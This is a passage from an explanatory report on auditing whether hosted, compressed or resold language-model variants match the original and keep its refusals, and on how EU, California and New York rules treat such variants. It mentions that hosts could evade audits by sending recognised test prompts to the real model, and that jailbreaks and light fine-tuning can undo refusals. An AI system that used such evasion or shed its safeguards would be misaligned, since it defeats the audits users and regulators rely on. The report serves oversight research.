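Moonshot sells a competing service, so it benefits from publicising other hosts' faults, but it has released the test program and half of the test requests for others to use. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer set of checks that takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. The checks include long mathematics problems because short tests can miss damage from compression. Incorrect sampling settings had caused many of the earlier complaints.

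These comparisons measure mathematics and tool use, not refusals, and don't show whether the weights are the same. Li and colleagues, whose company routes requests between hosts, don't assume that endpoints with the same model name run identical weights.

### Model equality testing

A more general check compares the text itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples:

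1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, such as openings of Wikipedia paragraphs for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, such as the published weights on the tester's own machine, and about ten from the endpoint, with the same sampling settings.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time, which shows how large it would be by chance.

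The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy. For each prompt it is

distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets.

Similarity here is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference produces "The cat sat" and "The cat slept", while the endpoint produces "A dog sat" and "A dog ran". The two answers within each set match in two positions. Only one of the four comparisons between the sets has a match ("sat"), so the average is 0.25. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

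The other two ways of dividing the same four answers into pairs give distances of −1 and −2.5. The real division gives the largest of the three distances, but that would happen by chance one time in three. With hundreds of answers, there are far more ways to divide them, so a real difference is easier to distinguish from chance.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies with a median success rate of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test also detected a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even when it was fine-tuned on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

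In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies. Eleven produced text that differed from the output of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that the company did not see the research before publication.

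An equality test can detect that an endpoint differs from the original model, but not whether it is less safe. The test would also flag a host that had made the model refuse more harmful requests, or one that had only lowered the temperature. Perplexity's answers, for example, seemed less varied than the original's. On a coding benchmark, larger distances from the original were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy. A failed test is therefore a good reason to measure refusals. The test also misses many altered copies, so a pass leaves some doubt.

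### Substituted models

Cai and colleagues found that light compression is especially hard to detect from text. Their classifiers, trained to distinguish the text of original models from that of 8-bit copies, were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy when telling unrelated models apart. Model equality testing usually detected 8-bit copies of smaller models only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

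A dishonest host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test prompts and sending those to the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to resist such evasion. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The tester then uses the copy to score all the answers and records where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common across prompts.

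Substitution is a particular concern with unofficial resellers, which serve countries where the developer doesn't sell the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. The researchers examined three of the services in depth, testing eight models at each.

The researchers identified models by sending them chosen questions and matching the answers to a database of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller Chinese model. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms probably explain few of the 11. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, and the method can only match an endpoint to a model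 in its database.

Harmfulness scores were lower through resellers in some tests and higher in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to one jailbreak scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. GPT-5-mini's score on another jailbreak rose from 0.02 to 0.04 at one reseller. A researcher who relied on resellers could therefore judge the official model to be safer or more harmful than it is.

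An endpoint can match the right model and still behave differently. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The cause is unknown.

### Watching for changes

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These reveal small changes much more cheaply than long answers do. The method in Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this several times. It averages the logarithm of each token's probability, then calculates

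S = average over tokens of |earlier average − later average|.

A shuffling test, like the one in model equality testing, shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

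The main limitation is access to these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that could be reached through OpenRouter returned them, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies whose APIs did not provide them in March 2025.

Tests that use only text can be nearly as sensitive if the prompts are well chosen. The most sensitive prompts are those on which two tokens' scores are almost tied, as in the earlier example of a refusal. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They later check whether the mix of answers has changed. Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods.

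Neither method shows what changed, because new chips, new software or a new model can each trigger an alarm. An auditor therefore has to follow up with tests of behaviour.

### Recomputing an answer

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can recompute an endpoint's answer, but exact agreement is too strict a standard. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends partly on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts.

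Their method allows for this noise. To pick a token at random, the software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to every token's score and takes the highest total. If the host and the auditor start their random-number generators from the same seed, they add the same numbers, and over 98% of their tokens match. For each token the auditor calculates

gap = total for the auditor's token − total for the host's token.

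The gap is the auditor's total for its own token minus its total for the host's token, so it is zero when the tokens match. If the totals are 7.2 and 7.1, rounding could explain the gap of 0.1. A gap of 4.2 would suggest that the host used different weights or settings. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with gaps from machines known to use the expected weights and settings.

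Someone with a model's weights can check which version a provider serves by recomputing its output with the same random numbers and comparing the tokens. With 300 tokens, this method distinguished 4-bit copies from originals almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes to Llama 3.1 8B, such as an 8-bit attention cache, took up to a few thousand tokens, and differences between chips made subtle changes harder to detect. At a temperature of 0 there are no random numbers to share, so anyone with suitable hardware can check public hosts of open-weight models without the hosts' help. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can run this check.

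Cryptographic proofs would not require a trusted copy, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

### What hardware attestation proves

Hardware attestation would let a host prove which model file it runs without giving outsiders the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. When software loads, the hardware calculates its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. If the loaded program also hashes the model's weights, an outsider can compare the result with the hash of the safety-tested file.

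A match is strong evidence that the tested file is in the protected area, provided the chip and its manufacturer are trustworthy. It doesn't show that the file is safe, and it doesn't cover a system prompt or filter that runs elsewhere. The host could also answer some users from another machine, unless the protected program signs each answer or encrypts its connection to the user.

Attestation is also stricter than a test of behaviour. A 4-bit copy of a model has a different hash from the 16-bit original even if both refuse the same requests, so a regulator would need to approve a separate hash for every variant. Cai and colleagues consider attestation more practical than cryptographic proof because it slows the model less, but it requires chips that support it and a host that agrees to use it.

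### Comparing countries

The audits above compared hosts or dates, not one service from several countries. Ablove and colleagues came closest when they checked Chinese chatbots from three places outside mainland China. The same methods could also compare countries. An auditor without a closed model's weights can use the service in one country as the reference for another.

A company may infer a user's country from the internet connection, the account's billing address or phone number, or the language. An auditor needs to change these one at a time. For example, one account could send the same English prompts through connections in France and India. Then a French account and an Indian account could send the same prompts through a single connection. If the answers differ only in the second test, the account's country matters and the connection probably doesn't.

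A model update halfway through an audit could look like a difference between countries. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 changes, which amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, or about a 7% chance that a given endpoint changes in any month. Sending matched requests within minutes of each other, in random order, largely removes this problem.

The auditor also needs several accounts in each country. In Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so an auditor with only one account could have mistaken a local fault for a national policy. A second account in the same country can also serve as the null version.

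Using both neutral and sensitive prompts helps outsiders tell a different model from a different filter, because neutral prompts, such as the Wikipedia openings, rarely trigger a safety filter, while sensitive ones often do.

| Neutral prompts | Sensitive prompts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No difference large enough to detect |
| Same | Different | A different filter, or a narrow change to the model |
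| Different | Same | Different precision, hardware or settings, with little effect on refusals |
| Different | Different | A different model or system prompt, perhaps with a different filter |

Comparing outputs on text unrelated to safety can reveal a different version, because changes to the weights often affect that text too. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on code changed how it continued Wikipedia passages. The method is less reliable for detecting light compression, which may leave no visible trace in neutral text. Different outputs also don't prove that the weights differ, since a hidden system prompt that names the user's country could change every answer.

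Error codes, identical refusal messages, and answers that stop halfway can also reveal a filter. But some filters pass the request to another model instead of blocking it. If the classifier on Claude Fable 5 were stricter in one country, users there would get more answers from Opus 4.8. Someone testing with sensitive prompts would then detect a second model, even though Fable's weights were the same in every country.

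An auditor comparing five countries would need 1,250 answers if each country were tested with 25 neutral prompts and ten answers to each. That many answers are easy to collect, but a test with a large enough sample will also detect harmless differences, such as those caused by running the model on two makes of chip. The auditor would still have to run an equivalence test on refusals, which needs many more prompts.

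Getting the accounts may be the hardest part, as it is for Chinese chatbots that accept only local phone numbers. A company may also suspend accounts that send hundreds of harmful requests. A regulator could ask the company for test accounts, but the company could treat those differently, so the regulator would also need accounts that the company can't distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

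## What developers report about variants, and what the rules require

Outsiders would need to run fewer audits if developers published a comparison with the original model for every variant they serve. Some developers publish partial comparisons, mainly for files they compressed themselves. The rules in the European Union, California and New York rarely require a full comparison.

### What developers publish

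Developers are clearest about precision when they release the compressed file themselves. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so its safety results presumably describe the same file people download. Moonshot AI reported Kimi K2 Thinking's benchmark scores at 4 bits, but those scores measure ability, not refusals.

Apple compressed the language model it put on iPhones in 2025, which has about 3 billion weights, to 2 bits per weight, and published how this changed the model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge. Meta published a similar comparison in 2024 for compressed versions of two small Llama 3.2 models, and said they met the same safety requirements as the originals. Both companies applied the low precision during training, which may have protected the models' refusals, but quality scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

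Smaller models with their own names tend to get their own safety tests. Anthropic, for example, published a separate system card, or safety report, for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek reported R1's unsafe answers with and without its external risk control, so a host can see the effect of leaving the control out. The safety scores given earlier for R1's six distilled models came from outside researchers.

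Results by country are harder to find. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives one combined safety result for several languages. That result could hide gaps as wide as those Choi and colleagues found between countries for the related Gemini 3 Flash.

Some documents also cover only some of a developer's models. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, applies to its mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. A government customer with a specialised Claude model therefore can't assume that the constitution describes how that model is meant to behave.

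### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from highly capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they have to test and report.

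The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories to the code, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Apple, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not listed. If the EU AI Act covers their models, they have to show compliance in another way.

A signatory sends a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report has to describe the versions on offer, including how their risks and safeguards differ. It also has to include the system prompt and compare test scores across versions. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a report on variants. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

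The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. A rise in over-refusal would probably not count as a systemic risk, nor would most small changes in bias.

Recital (b) commits signatories to consider, as far as they can foresee, "the computing resources available at inference time" (when the model is answering users). The stated reason is that these resources can affect how well safeguards work. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of extra computing power, which lets a model reason for longer. But a shortage of memory that leads hosts to compress a model is equally foreseeable, so the recital supports testing models at the precision users will get. Recitals guide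 the interpretation of the commitments but don't add separate duties.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

A developer can avoid some of the work by comparing a model with a "safe reference model". The reference must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference, and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues then set three conditions for treating the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk:

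1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor increases.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

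For these comparisons "model" means a single version, so a developer could apparently compare a 4-bit copy with its own 16-bit original.

If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to get it tested by independent evaluators, give outside researchers free access to it, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If it qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly report updates that apply to a developer's most capable models. The developer still has to justify in the Model Report its claim that the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

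The second condition is a poor test of a compressed model. It treats a lower score as safer, which makes sense when the score measures skill at designing weapons. But compression can reduce a model's skill slightly and its refusals a lot, as it did in several of Kadadekar's builds. Those models were far too small to count as a systemic risk, but a large model with the same pattern would satisfy the condition.

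The third condition should cover such a case, because losing refusals changes the model's tendencies. A developer that never measured refusals could say it knew of no difference, but experiments have now shown that compression can remove refusals, which arguably gives a developer reasonable grounds to check.

If a copy of a model refuses less often than the original, how much that matters also depends on why the developer considered the original safe. The copy is no more dangerous with respect to biological weapons if the original was too weak to help with one even without its refusals. But if the developer relied on refusals and classifiers, the change undermines the developer's argument that the model is safe. Signatories have to report the risks both with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out, so the AI Office should be able to tell which case applies.

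### When a change requires a new report

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". Examples include a material change in how people use the model, or in the model's capabilities or tendencies, such as through further training, new tools or more computing power at inference. Compression isn't among the examples, but if it made the model refuse far less often, that would be a material change in the model's tendencies.

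A developer that makes the change deliberately has to finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. A developer that tests a compressed copy only after launch could therefore discover that it has already broken its commitment.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention distillation and quantization among the techniques that make it harder to tell one model from the next. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) likewise interprets this to mean that the developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model. The developer's duties therefore cover every compressed copy, but no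 copy automatically needs a new set of documents.

Someone else who changes the model becomes its legal "provider" only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text, so when the number of weights stays the same, the test depends on the amount of text. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a local company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to meet the test. Ordinary rounding to 4 bits involves no training, and regional tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of those 5 trillion tokens.

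The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety behaviour has changed, because fewer than 100 training examples can undo a model's safety training or teach it to censor. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its compute threshold and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive regulation. That aim is reasonable for paperwork on copyright and training data, but the threshold leaves most changes to what a model refuses outside the rules for models. Neither the FAQ nor the Commission's guidelines are legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

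Distilled models can also fall below the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. They count the compute used to generate the student's training examples, unless those examples are public, and the compute used to train any existing weights the student started from. The total for the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 would therefore include Llama's training compute but not R1's.

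A company can become a model's provider in the EU without modifying the model. This happens when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution, but the company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

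| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Modified versions | New report if "substantially modified" | Same |
| Distilled models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Location | No specific clause | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

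Both laws require developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report lists the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires developers to report refusal rates, results for each language or the precision at which they tested the model.

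Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts. It could choose a strict test, such as any measurable loss of refusals, or a lenient one under which compression never counts. It must follow the test it publishes, because it can be fined for breaking its own framework.

The first version of the RAISE Act included models made by "knowledge distillation" from a larger one in its definition of a frontier model, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The amendment removed that clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the change as bringing New York into line with California. Small models distilled from a frontier model will now usually fall outside both laws, even though distilled models often don't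 refuse requests that the original model would.

The new office that will run New York's law can consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for variant records without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing statement, under which a developer reporting an incident with a copy that another company has altered may describe the limits of what it knows.

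### One 4-bit copy under all the rules

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, runs its safety tests at 16 bits, and sells the model in the EU and the United States. Users in Portugal get a 4-bit copy. The duties depend heavily on who made the copy.

| Rule | The developer made the copy | An independent host made it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Describe it in the Model Report; reassess before release if the change materially undermines the safety case | No duty for the host |
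| Commission guidelines | Same model, same provider | Host doesn't become the provider |
| SB 53 | New report only if the developer's own test calls it "substantially modified" | No duty, because the host didn't train a frontier model |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53, if the law covers the model | No duty, for the same reason |

In the cases in the right-hand column, nobody has to measure whether the copy still refuses harmful requests. The host may have separate duties under the AI Act as the provider of an AI system, but these guidelines don't cover them. If the users were in Kenya, the EU's rules might not apply even to a copy made by the developer, because those rules concern models on the EU market.

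### Should every variant have its own report?

The best argument for separate reports on variants is that a report on the original model can be wrong about what users get. Perplexity served a compressed copy of R1 1776 in which censorship had returned, and a short comparison before launch would probably have caught this. Customers could also use such reports to choose between hosts, and regulators could use them to check whether users in their country had weaker protection than people elsewhere.

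Companies can reply that testing costs money and takes safety staff away from more useful work. This is a serious objection to a full risk assessment, since the EU Code treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. But a basic comparison costs much less. Testing three properties in two languages, with 250 prompts for each property in each language, takes 3,000 replies from the two versions together. That is enough for a margin of about 5 points at 10% churn, and a company that serves a whole country can afford it.

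The number of builds is a bigger problem, because volunteers publish many compressed files of each popular open model, and requiring a report on every file would be unworkable. A rule could instead apply to publicly available variants that a company serves to more than a certain number of users. The EU Code already gives special weight to widely used versions.

Publishing the results could also help attackers, who would learn which country's variant refuses least. For weapons and cyberattacks, this risk is a good reason to give the details to a regulator and publish only whether the variant passed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow developers to remove sensitive details if they describe, as far as security permits, what they removed and why. Secrecy is less useful for ordinary refusals, because anyone with access can measure them with a few hundred prompts. A developer that finds a serious weakness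 should in any case fix it before release.

Developers can't report on copies they don't control and may not know about. Hosts are better placed to report, because they have the model file and chose the settings. Developers could help by publishing test prompts and the original model's results on them, as Moonshot AI does for tool calls. A rule requiring hosts to report still wouldn't cover people who run models on their own machines, or hosts in countries that don't enforce it.

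A short record for every widely served variant therefore seems a reasonable minimum, with a full assessment only when the record shows a problem or the possible harm is catastrophic. The main gap to close is that the present rules mostly don't cover independent hosts.

### A sample record

Corvid-2 is an invented model, and "country B" is an invented country. A record for its local variant might look like this:

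| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | Corvid-2, 16-bit weights |
| Variant | Corvid-2-B, with the fingerprint of the exact file |
| What changed | Weights rounded to 4 bits with AWQ; system prompt names the country and summarises its law; no further training |
| Where served | Web app and API in country B, from 2 November 2026 |
| Safeguards present | Trained refusals; the original's input and output classifiers |
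| Safeguards missing | Human review of usage logs, because local law keeps the logs in country B |
| Omissions required by law | Opinion polls in the two days before an election; users see a notice |
| Test settings | Local system prompt and the temperature users get; classifiers off unless stated |
| Null version | Original run twice; 2.1% of labels changed |
| Test dates | 12–16 October 2026 |
| Tester | The developer's evaluation team; a university laboratory labelled 10% of replies without knowing the version |

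The results follow in a second table, along with the margins the developer set before testing. Each shift is in percentage points, with a 90% interval.

| Test | Prompts | Original | Variant | Shift | Churn | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests, English | 1,600 | 4.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 (−0.3 to +1.3) | 3.5% | 2 | Pass |
| Complied with harmful requests, local language | 1,600 | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 (+0.1 to +1.9) | 4.5% | 2 | Pass |
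| Same requests in local language, classifiers on | 1,600 | 0.5% | 0.6% | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) | 0.5% | 0.5 | Pass |
| Refused harmless requests, local language | 1,000 | 6.0% | 10.0% | +4.0 (+2.5 to +5.5) | 8.4% | 5 | Unclear |
| Gave false answers, local language | 800 | 18.0% | 19.0% | +1.0 (−0.5 to +2.5) | 7.0% | 3 | Pass |
| Gave stereotyped answers, local language | 1,200 | 12.0% | 12.5% | +0.5 (−0.6 to +1.6) | 5.0% | 3 | Pass |

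The variant in the second row passes, although it is probably slightly worse than the original. A regulator who thinks the 2-point margin is too generous can see the figures and object to it.

The fourth row is unresolved. If the true rise in refusals of harmless requests is 4 points, the developer would need about 5,200 prompts to have a good chance of showing that the rise is within the margin. Rewriting the summary of local law in the system prompt might take less work, since a stricter prompt is a likely cause of the extra refusals, but the developer would then have to repeat the tests and create a new dated record.
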